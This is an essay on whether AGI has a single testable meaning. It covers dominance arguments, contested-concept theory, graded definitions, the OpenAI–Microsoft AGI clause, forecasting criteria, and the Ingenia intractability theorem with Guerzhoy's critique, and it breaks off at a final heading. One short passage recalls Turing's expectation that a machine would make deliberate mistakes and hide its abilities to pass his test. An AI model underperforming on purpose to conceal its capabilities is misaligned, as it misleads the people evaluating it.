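Most skeptics point to abilities that machines lack. The argument against these skeptics can be stated exactly in terms of dominance, which means scoring at least as well as people on every test in a set and better on at least one.

Suppose there are *n* tests. Call the human score on the first test *h*₁ and the system's score *s*₁, and so on up to *h*ₙ and *s*ₙ. Someone defines AGI by giving each test a weight, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, according to how much it matters. No weight is negative, and at least one is above zero. A system is AGI under this definition if its weighted total is at least as high as the human total. The system's lead is

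*w*₁(*s*₁ − *h*₁) + *w*₂(*s*₂ − *h*₂) + … + *w*ₙ(*s*ₙ − *h*ₙ).

If the system does at least as well as people on every test, none of these terms is negative, so the sum can't be negative and the system is AGI whatever the weights are. Two people who disagree about whether mathematics matters more than conversation must still agree that the system is AGI.

In the table below, people score 60, 70 and 50 on three tests. The first system beats them on all three. The second matches the first system's scores except on the third test, where it scores well below people.

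| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 56 |
| System ahead on every test | 80 | 90 | 75 | 82 | 79 |
| System with a jagged profile | 80 | 90 | 30 | 67 | 52 |

The first system leads by 20, 20 and 25 points. Its overall lead is an average of those numbers, so it is always between 20 and 25 as long as the weights add up to 1. The jagged system's result depends on the weights. It wins by 67 to 60 with equal weights, but people win by 56 to 52 if the third test counts for 0.6. The verdict changes when the third test has exactly half the weight. The choice of weights is irrelevant only if a system is never behind, because someone can reverse the result by giving nearly all the weight to a test on which people are ahead.

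The argument also covers definitions that are not weighted sums, as long as a higher score never counts against a system. For example, someone might judge systems and people by their worst result because they think a general intelligence should have no serious weakness. The first system then beats people, with a score of 75 to their 50, and the jagged one loses with 30.

This argument doesn't cover every definition. If AGI means scoring 95 on every test, a system can outperform people on all of them and still fail. But people fail too, so anyone who adopts this definition has to say that people lack general intelligence. Chen and colleagues state their conclusion about large language models (LLMs) conditionally for a similar reason: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". They acknowledge that some people, like Gopnik, deny that even humans have general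 intelligence, but they set that view aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous, singled this out as the important step in their argument.

Turing's game is another exception, because a machine that answered every arithmetic question instantly and correctly would reveal that it wasn't a person. Turing expected a successful machine to make mistakes on purpose. A machine could therefore beat people on every ordinary test and still fail his, unless it hid its abilities.

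A definition may also depend on something other than scores, such as the resources a system uses. Bach's complaint about vast computing power is one example, and a reader of Leiter Reports suggested comparing machines only with humans who need the same energy and space. One could treat efficiency as a fourth test, but then a machine would have to beat people at that too before the weights stopped mattering.

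Chen and colleagues claim that language models can do *almost* all the cognitive tasks that people can, which falls short of dominance. It allows for a jagged profile, and so for a dispute about weights. Their best answer is that people have jagged profiles too, since no individual is good at everything. David Duffy, another reader of Daily Nous, compared the failings of language models with neurological conditions, such as a form of amnesia, and doubted that people with those conditions stop being generally intelligent. He seems right about the patients, but the comparison doesn't settle how many such gaps a system can have at once and still be generally intelligent, and Chen and colleagues have already said that any exact limit would be arbitrary.

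### What "every test" includes

The mathematics of dominance is simple because the set of tests is fixed, but when people argue that "machines beat people on every test," they could mean at least three different sets.

The claim that machines outperform people may mean that they do so on every existing test. This can be checked on a given day, but a new test can overturn it. Marcus and his co-authors also deny that success on existing benchmarks shows generality. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train a system on the benchmark itself or on very similar material. Marcus and his co-authors cite research on medical models that still answered correctly when key information was missing, yet became unstable after small changes in the questions. They also recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them,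 even photographs they had never seen, though nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

Marcus and his co-authors accept that a general intelligence would presumably do well on benchmarks, but they don't consider high scores sufficient. They also want reliable performance in unfamiliar situations and the ability to pursue goals without constant human help.

Chen and colleagues can answer that they never relied on a single benchmark, and that unfamiliar situations can be turned into tests. The medical researchers did this by removing information and altering the questions. In another study that Marcus and his co-authors cite, language models often gave the same ratings as people when judging the reliability of news sources, but for different reasons. They also gave confident ratings where the evidence was thin and human judges held back. A test that took marks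 off for unjustified confidence would detect that difference. If a system went on to beat people on all these harder tests too, much of the objection would disappear. Marcus and his co-authors would still hold that AGI must, by definition, pursue goals of its own, a requirement that Chen and colleagues reject.

"Every test" may instead mean every test that anyone could devise. Then no new test could overturn the claim, but nobody could finish checking it. Taken literally, the claim is also false of every digital computer. Turing noted in 1950 that, by his 1936 theorem, any such machine will answer some yes-or-no question wrongly or never answer it. Another machine or a person may get that question right, and so do better on that test. Turing didn't think this made people superior, since they often give wrong answers too and could never beat all machines at once.

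Other counterexamples are less serious. Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humor, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream, and each could be made into a test. A supporter of the dominance argument would want to exclude the strawberries as irrelevant to intelligence, and perhaps keep the sense of humor, but would then have to explain why. One general way to do this is to specify a task distribution, which sets which tasks count and how often each is tested. Whoever specifies it has chosen the tests and their weights, and so has nearly written a definition.

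Finally, it may mean every test that has a human score. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because a machine can't be shown to outperform people on a test without one. It also excludes odd cases such as controlling eight arms independently, as an octopus can. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody thinks less of human intelligence because people can't do this. But somebody must still decide whose score to use. Beating the average person on every test is much easier than beating the best specialist on each, which no single human could do.

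Human scores are also easier to collect for some tasks than for others. A researcher can pay a few hundred people to spend an hour on puzzles, but not to each run a company for ten years under comparable conditions. Tests with a human score are therefore likely to be short and easy to mark, unlike much of the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

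## The case that AGI has no single testable meaning

Choosing which tests count is a large part of defining AGI, and people choose differently. A system might do most office jobs but need thousands of attempts to learn a new board game. Someone who follows OpenAI's charter might call it AGI because of the work it can do, but someone who follows the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks, would not. They could agree about everything the system has done, so more examples of its work would not settle their disagreement.

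People who think AGI has no single testable meaning believe many disputes about it are like this one. They say that the rival definitions measure different things and that people choose between them based partly on their values.

### Family resemblance and contested concepts

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that people use the word "game" without difficulty even though no single feature is common to all games. Many games have a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall doesn't win anything. Many need an opponent, but solitaire does not. He found only overlapping similarities among games, which he called family resemblances because some members of a family may share a nose and others a way of walking, with no one feature common to them all.

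If "AGI" is a word of this kind, there may be no condition that every AGI must meet, and an impossibility proof needs one. The obvious candidate is generality. But *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight things that AI researchers have meant by generality. One is the variety of tasks a system can do, and another is whether engineers could train it to do any task. A newborn can learn almost anything but can do very little, so it is general only in the second sense.

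Family resemblance explains why a word has no neat definition, but not why people argue over it. Hardly anyone argues about whether solitaire is a game. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described words that people do argue over, such as "democracy", which he called essentially contested concepts. Calling a country a democracy credits it with an achievement that has several parts, such as elections that can remove a government, equality among citizens, and active participation in politics. Two people can agree on all the facts about a country and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about elections and the other about equality. Gallie thought such disputes were reasonable and that no argument would end them.

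General intelligence is similar in that it counts as an achievement, has many parts, and can be judged differently depending on how someone weights those parts. The jagged system, for example, beat people under one set of weights and lost under another. Gallie also required the rivals to share an example whose standing they all accept. The human mind is the natural candidate, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. The paper concludes only that nobody can assume the dispute will end just because machines improve.

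That claim is weaker than saying that evidence can never settle the matter, and it is easier to defend. If a system outperformed people on every test, that would settle any dispute that was only about how much each test matters.

### Proposals to drop the term

Blili-Hamelin and his 15 co-authors conclude that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's main goal, and they decline to offer their own definition of it.

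Their first objection is that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus. Two laboratories can both say they are working toward AGI without noticing that their goals differ. Their second objection is that the vagueness makes for bad science. A researcher who is testing a hypothesis should say in advance what result would count against it, while one who is exploring can see what turns up. When the hypothesis is that a system shows signs of AGI, it is hard to tell whether the researcher was testing or exploring, because almost any good result can be made to fit afterward.

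Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that researchers often present choices about values, such as OpenAI's choice to define AGI by economic value, as purely technical. They think that money and luck can push a field toward goals with little scientific or social merit, such as a top score on a popular benchmark. They also say that the promise of a general tool lets people put off deciding what it is for, and that the people the technology will affect get little say in its goals.

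They do not object to contested words in general. Fairness is also contested, and researchers have given it several conflicting mathematical definitions. This comparison supports choosing a definition first. A bank can't find out whether its lending software is fair in every sense, but once it picks one definition, it can check whether the software meets it.

The authors recommend replacing AGI with many specific goals, a variety of approaches, and wider participation in choosing them. They consider the reply that researchers should improve the definition instead, and admit they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids their complaints. They still prefer to drop AGI, partly because people want it as a single goal that unites the field, and partly because the words "intelligence" and "general" lead to hype however carefully someone defines them.

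This argument is about what researchers should aim for, and it does not show that claims about AGI are untestable once the speaker has chosen a meaning. If everyone gave up the word, they could still ask whether a given system can do most office jobs, and the question would be clearer than before. The computer scientist Ben Recht takes much the same view of existing systems in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. He finds them useful in many ways and says, "I don't think it matters whether or not they're artificially generally intelligent."

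Dropping the term "AGI" does not guarantee more specific claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. But according to The Decoder, they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes.

### Scoring the definitions

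Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, keeps the word and grades its definitions. The question is how well each one would serve as a public standard for deciding whether a system is AGI. Each definition gets a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Is there a test whose result competent people would agree on?
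2. Does the definition require breadth, with the range of tasks fixed in advance or with tasks the system was not prepared for?
3. Does it say whether the system must act on its own, or whether answering prompts is enough?
4. Does it say exactly what the system has to match, for example which humans?
5. Does the rule keep the same meaning over time, so that old and new results are comparable?

Aguilera Briones grouped the definitions into five kinds and graded one example of each.

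| What the definition measures | Agreed test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard to match | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Doing paid work (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Position on a scale of levels (Google DeepMind) | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Matching an educated adult on psychological tests | high | high | partial | high | partial |
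| Learning new tasks efficiently (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

There is no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements the marks are meant to reveal. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who may change the rule. A company that profits from saying AGI has arrived might still have written a good definition, but people would be right to want somebody else to apply it.

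Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the first kind of definition, and only if one accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The systems were at the lowest level of DeepMind's scale. They failed the psychological tests because of serious weaknesses in long-term memory, and they failed Chollet's test because they did badly on unfamiliar puzzles. There was not enough evidence about the replacement of workers to judge the claim under OpenAI's definition.

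"Outperforms a well-educated adult" could mean doing better on tasks the speaker has picked, or having no serious gap anywhere in an educated adult's range of abilities. The systems passed on the first reading and failed on the second, so the result depended on a choice that was left unstated. Newer systems may get different results.

The marks deserve little weight. The framework comes from a preprint, and nobody has validated it. Its sole author, Aguilera Briones, chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave all the marks, and acknowledges that independent judges might mark differently. Aguilera Briones also assembled the definition with the worst marks from phrases that recur in the debate, and nobody had proposed it in that form. Because it was vague, it was likely to do badly on criteria that reward precision.

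The framework also depends on values, as its author concedes. Someone who wanted an early warning of danger might prefer a definition that sometimes gives a false alarm, and would grade the five kinds differently. Aguilera Briones replies that the framework never declares any system to be AGI, and that its criteria are public, so people can dispute them. This is a fair defense of publishing the criteria, but it doesn't justify the grades.

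### Whether the term was clear all along

Gary Marcus thinks that people exaggerate the confusion. He writes in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that the definition has been "reasonably clear" for a long time. In May 2023 he described AGI as a flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability" at least comparable to those of people. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who popularized the term, approved this wording. So did Peter Voss, who probably coined the term independently.

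Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also proposed concrete tests for a bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk. An AGI should be able to explain the characters' motives after watching a film or reading a novel, and cook competently in a kitchen it has never seen. In the hardest test, it should turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

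He says companies and enthusiasts blurred the meaning of AGI by changing it. He thinks defining AGI by paid work abandons the original idea, because engineers could automate each job with a separate narrow program without ever building a general one. If he is right, much of the disagreement is recent and self-serving, and the remedy is to return to the earlier meaning.

Goertzel, Legg and Voss approved the definition, which is good evidence of a shared core of meaning. But the definition isn't testable, because people can fully accept it and disagree about what counts as "comparable" reliability or which humans set the standard. The concrete tests are much easier to apply, but they revive the old disputes. A cooking test, for instance, requires hands, whereas Chen and colleagues deny that a general intelligence needs a body.

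Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reply in June 2026. He compared AGI to a destination that is clear from far away and becomes vague only on approach. A driver 200 miles from London knows which way to go and doesn't need to know where the city begins. Near the edge of the city, passengers may disagree about whether they have arrived, without doubting that London is a real place. In the same way, disputes about AGI may be growing only because machines are getting close to it, and not because the idea is incoherent.

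The comparison explains why the term was useful for years without a precise definition. Nobody in 2002 needed one to see that a chess computer was not what Goertzel had in mind. It also suggests that the dispute might end as machines become more capable, just as passengers who disagreed at the edge of the city will agree in Trafalgar Square. But if Gallie is right that people disagree because they value different things, some of them will go on disagreeing even about a machine far more capable than today's.

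People may also have meant different things by AGI all along. For a long time, progress toward a machine that could do office work might have looked the same as progress toward one that could learn like a child, so people might have noticed the difference only when someone claimed to have reached AGI. Irving's comparison fits a single idea with a blurred edge, but OpenAI's charter and Chollet seem to be describing two different ideas.

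### Agreeing on who decides

People who disagree about what AGI means may still be able to agree on who decides when it has been achieved. OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong reason to try, because a good deal of money depended on that decision. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. At first OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had been achieved, and Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare it too early, according to Fortune (2025).

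The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly contained a more exact test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, according to which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Marcus called this absurd, since by that standard the iPhone became AGI long ago. The test is absurd as a description of intelligence, but it makes some sense in a contract, because it released OpenAI from its obligations only once it could pay its investors in full. The companies could still have disagreed about how much a system was able to earn.

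In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an outside expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), the company would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

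The panel would have removed OpenAI's power to decide alone, but the announcement did not specify its members or criteria. In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement published by Microsoft that "the contractual definition of AGI" had not changed. The agreement was private, so outsiders could not judge whether that definition was good. Under the published terms, the panel could have blocked a premature claim by OpenAI, but it could not have ruled that AGI had arrived unless OpenAI declared it first.

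This arrangement lasted six months. Under an amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI's payments run through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. These dates and the payment cap replaced a term that the companies might have disputed. The announcement mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that the panel no longer existed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed to reporters in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

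Forecasters can't do that, because the arrival of AGI is what they want to predict. The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about it, each with a list of criteria. In the easier one, Metaculus (2023) asks when developers will announce a "weakly general" system, a single piece of software that can do several things a typical college-educated person finds easy. The system must do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, learn to play the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge, and pass a Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition.

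The harder question does not include the word "weakly". A copy of it on the prediction site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, describes a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and participants can send pictures and sound as well as text. The system must also be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a model car from instructions.

Either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers can settle Metaculus's easier question. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's writer and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Forecasters therefore know how the question will be settled, and the website can score their predictions. But the rule allows developers to vouch for their own system, which is the kind of arrangement that Aguilera Briones's audit is meant to expose.

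Such a procedure settles only whether a system has met the listed criteria. On a related Manifold question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one person bet against AGI because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single unified system. The bet was sensible, but we can learn little from it about whether machines would be generally intelligent by then. Another person refused to bet because the question depended on the agreement of "industry experts", whom he considered biased.

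*Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small play-money market on Manifold about the harder Metaculus criteria. When a system meets those criteria, the man who opened the market will decide whether he feels comfortable calling it AGI. At one point bettors put the chance that he would not at 76 percent, though there were too few of them for the number to mean much. The outcome depends on how one man understands the ordinary meaning of "AGI", which the official criteria were written to avoid relying on.

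A ruling also binds only people who have agreed to accept it. Astronomers could settle the definition of a planet by vote in 2006 because most of them accept the International Astronomical Union's authority on such questions. No organization has that authority over the definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that buy AI systems and regulate them using definitions written elsewhere, often by the companies that sell them. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their definition when it stopped suiting them, but a government that had copied it into law would have had no part in those talks.

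## The theorem that human-like AI cannot be learned from data, and the objection to it

Anyone can choose a definition for a mathematical proof, as long as they state it so that readers can check the steps and judge whether the definition fits the idea being defined. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) did this for human-like AI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the best-known attempt to show mathematically that AGI is out of reach. They say they "formally prove" that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable.

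A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle but would need resources that grow too fast with the problem's size. For example, each extra component sentence in a formula doubles the number of rows in its truth table, so a formula with 100 component sentences needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

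Van Rooij and her co-authors dispute the claim that AGI is inevitable and close. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. They also quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They deny that anyone could find such a program in a realistic time by learning from human data.

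### An engineer with perfect data

The proof begins with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Dr. Ingenia can draw accurate, unbiased examples of what people do in different situations, whereas real engineers mostly use data from the internet, which is full of errors and stripped of context. Dr. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, real engineers must face something at least as hard.

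The task is called AI-by-Learning. In an example that makes its symbols easier to follow, people read a message and answer by pressing one of eight buttons.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | a situation, written as a string of zeros and ones | a message |
| *n* | the length of that string, a measure of how complex situations can be | 1,000 |
| *b* | a behavior, also written as a string | the button someone presses |
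| *B* | the set of all possible behaviors | the eight buttons |
| *B*ₛ | the behaviors a person might show in situation *s* | two of the buttons |
| *D* | the probability distribution from which the engineer draws pairs of *s* and *b* | messages together with people's answers |
| *A* | the algorithm the engineer is looking for | a program that presses buttons |
| *K* | the greatest length the program for *A* may have | the available memory |
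| *ε*(*n*) | the margin by which *A* must beat chance | 1/*n*, or 0.1 percentage points |
| *δ*(*n*) | how likely the engineer must be to find such an *A* | 1/*n*, or one chance in 1,000 |

Given *K* and a way of drawing examples from *D*, Dr. Ingenia must, with probability at least *δ*(*n*), find a program no longer than *K* for an algorithm that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

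The left side is the probability that the algorithm does something a person might do in a situation drawn from *D*. The fraction is the number of human-like behaviors divided by the number of possible behaviors, which is how often random choice would succeed. If two of eight buttons are suitable, random choice succeeds 25 percent of the time, so a program that succeeded 25.1 percent of the time would be good enough.

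Each margin can be tiny but must be non-negligible, which means that for some fixed number *d* it stays at or above 1/*n*^*d* once *n* is large enough. So 1/*n* and 1/*n*² qualify, but 1/2ⁿ shrinks too fast. Such a weak requirement makes the theorem stronger, because if nobody can meet it, nobody can build anything closer to a person either.

Dr. Ingenia may also choose the type of algorithm, as long as it is at least as expressive as simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines. The choice can be limited to programs that run quickly, and any difficulty then lies in finding the program.

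### Telling a perfect program from a coin toss

Computer scientists usually prove that a problem is hard by showing that any method for solving it would also solve another problem they already know to be hard. They call this a reduction. For example, anyone who can multiply any two numbers can also square a number, so multiplying is at least as hard as squaring.

Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw pairs (*x*, *y*) from some distribution, where *x* is a string of *n* zeros and ones and *y* is a single zero or one. The solver also gets a size limit *k* and a promise that one of two cases holds:

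1. There is an efficient program of size at most *k* that always predicts *y* correctly from *x*.
2. No program of size at most *k*, however slow, predicts *y* correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*δ*)).

Here *δ* is a constant between 0 and 1, not the function in the table. If *δ* is 1/2 and *n* is 10,000, then *n*^(1−*δ*) is 100, and the best program in the second case beats a coin toss by at most 1/2¹⁰⁰. The solver must determine which case holds.

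The solver has only the examples, not the program, so telling a perfect program from a coin toss is harder than it sounds. In 2022, Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists think that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and the theorem about AI depends on this assumption.

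The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behavior, and set *K* equal to *k*. There are now two possible behaviors, so chance is 1/2.
3. Run the method on some examples and test the resulting program on new ones. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
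4. In the first case a perfect program exists, so the method must sometimes find one that clearly beats chance, and enough repetitions make this almost certain. In the second case no program within the size limit can noticeably beat chance, so even the best one will be right about half the time.
5. The best program's score therefore reveals which case holds. The number of runs and tests grows only as a fixed power of *n*, so the whole procedure is fast. Hirahara's result rules out any such procedure, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast method.

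Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

### Decoys and the limits of the result

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind", and they call such systems decoys. They reason that engineers can't spend an astronomical amount of time on training, so engineers must either stop too early or use a method that doesn't solve the problem. Either way, they argue, the resulting systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

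They extend the argument to single capacities such as language and reasoning, since people can use each in an unlimited range of situations. They also think that building the capacities separately and joining them together would not help, because engineers who could do both quickly would have a fast way to build the whole, which their argument rules out.

The theorem covers less than this. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, but has only examples of behavior to work with. An engineer who copied a brain one cell at a time, or wrote a program from a correct theory of the mind, would have other information, and the proof does not show that they would fail. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes making human-like or human-level minds in general as intractable.

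A machine can also be human-level without being human-like. The strongest chess programs make moves that no person would consider, and those moves are errors under AI-by-Learning. Under OpenAI's charter, a machine has to do the work well, but it doesn't have to do it the way a person would. Even a flawless proof that human-like behavior can't be learned from data would therefore not rule out that kind of AGI.

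Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger argument against claims that AGI is inevitable. They argue that nobody can claim this without a procedure that provably finds AGI in a realistic time, and nobody has one. Engineers often have good reason to expect success without a proof, so this standard is demanding, but it is fair for a claim of inevitability.

### Two distributions under one letter

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published his objection in November 2024. He does not dispute Hirahara's result, but he thinks van Rooij and colleagues mistakenly use *D* in two senses. When they describe Dr. Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behavior. In their proof, it is any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly, and in their appendix they require a method that learns "regardless of the distribution".

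The switch matters in step 2 of the reduction, where Dr. Ingenia's method receives examples that may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behavior very well might fail on these examples, and then we couldn't tell from its score which case holds. Similarly, someone who can multiply only by ten can't square seven.

If *D* can be any such distribution, the proof works, but AI-by-Learning is then the task of learning any quickly computable rule from examples. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work that some of these rules can't be learned efficiently. There is also no sign that people can learn them all, so few would accept that every AGI must do this.

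Human behavior is much more orderly. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. Guerzhoy contrasts this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string that looks random. A computer can calculate the string quickly, but nobody knows how to work backward from it to the text. The proof allows behavior like the hash function's, but van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that people behave this way.

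Guerzhoy applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by what they show. If the situations were these photographs and the behaviors were their labels, the same mathematics would prove that learning to label them is intractable. Yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do it in 2012. Guerzhoy admits a remote possibility that they succeeded at an intractable task, so he adds a clearly tractable one, learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The same reasoning would prove that this is intractable too.

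For some distributions, a program can meet the low bar in AI-by-Learning without learning anything. As an even simpler example, suppose the situations are typed questions and the possible behaviors are all strings of up to 100 characters. Hardly any of those strings are sensible replies, so random choice would almost never succeed. A program that always answers "I don't know" gives a reply that a person might give to a good share of the questions, so it beats chance by a wide margin and meets the standard.

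Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even their low standard, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". More demanding tests may well expose large differences between machines and people, but a system with such differences could still meet the theorem's standard, which requires only slightly better performance than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could raise the standard, but they would still have to prove that human behavior is hard to learn.

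### Hard problems with easy cases

The Ingenia Theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a fast method that works for every distribution, but many distributions, including the ones people care about, may still be easy to learn.

Guerzhoy illustrates this with satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a given logical formula can be true. For example, a party host might want to know whether any guest list meets a set of conditions such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob must stay away or Carol must come". This problem is NP-hard in general, but it is easy when no condition mentions more than two guests, a version known as 2-SAT. If Ann stays away then Bob must come, and if Bob comes then Carol must come, so the host can follow each chain of consequences and see whether it leads to a contradiction. When a condition mentions three guests, ruling one out still leaves a choice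 between the other two, and these choices multiply over many conditions.

SAT is NP-hard, but whether a particular host's problem is hard depends on the list. Guerzhoy thinks van Rooij and colleagues overlook the corresponding point about people. They have shown that some distributions are hard to learn, but not that human behavior is one of them.

This also undermines their claim that the difficulty of Dr. Ingenia's task is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one. Perfect data makes Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but having to cope with every possible distribution may make it harder. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

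The theorem also describes how the computing resources required grow as *n* increases, but not how much is required at any particular *n*. The situations people deal with have some finite complexity, so a proof that learning human behavior is intractable would still not show whether it is feasible at that size.

### What a repair would need

The precise definition of "human-like" that Guerzhoy asks for would be a mathematical description of the distribution of human behavior. Without one, nobody can prove that a method for learning that distribution would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

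Someone might try to avoid this by arguing that human behavior is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has treated it as significant that her proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. He answers that this restriction excludes far too little, because it still allows distributions full of ungrammatical strings that people would hardly ever write.

Another possible shortcut is to find one part of human behavior that is provably unlearnable. People can follow instructions, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function. Guerzhoy doubts that they could do this without pen and paper, and if the data included their written steps, the rule might be easy to learn. Removing the steps could make the task hard to learn but pointless. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key if the key were missing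 from the data, but that reveals nothing interesting about human intelligence.

Guerzhoy adds that where people carry out such complicated algorithms, somebody has probably already written the code. A machine trained on that code would have a much easier task. Anyone who argues this way must therefore find behavior that is unlearnable even from complete data, and explain why an AGI would have to learn it.

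A proof about human behavior would also have to account for a learner's built-in assumptions (its inductive biases). Any set of examples fits many different rules, so a learner needs a way to choose among them. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. Once it has learned to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect one anywhere. That suits photographs, but would be useless if the pixels were scrambled. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner has assumptions that suit every problem, but a human-like AI needs only assumptions that suit human behavior. Guerzhoy grants that these assumptions play no direct part in the existing proof. They would matter in a repaired one, because it would have to rule out every learner, including any well suited to human behavior.

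The Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024) gave an early summary of the theorem in its report of a talk by van Rooij, in which she and her colleagues presented the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This could mean that the theorem needs no assumptions about the class of models, or that it might fail once an engineer makes some.

The limit *K* on the length of the program creates a further difficulty, which Guerzhoy doesn't discuss. In the first case of Hirahara's proof, the hidden rule depends on whether the number of ones at certain positions in the string is odd or even. He notes that it is easy to find a rule that fits the examples by using a standard method for solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether any such rule can be written as a short program. For instance, a rule that uses every third position has a short description,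 but one that uses a random selection of positions may require a list of all of them.

Dr. Ingenia could therefore solve these particular cases with a longer program that lists the positions; the list needs only about *n* bits. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory, and engineers who want a human-like AI have no particular reason to insist on the shortest program. Hirahara's result still holds if the limit on program length is modestly higher. But nobody has proved that learning is NP-hard when the program can be any practical length, and he describes serious obstacles to proving it. Researchers have shown that some rules are hard to learn even then, but only by assuming that certain other problems, such as breaking a code, are hard.

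Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behavior can be learned from data, and he allows that people may never find assumptions that would make it possible. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

### The theorem in later work

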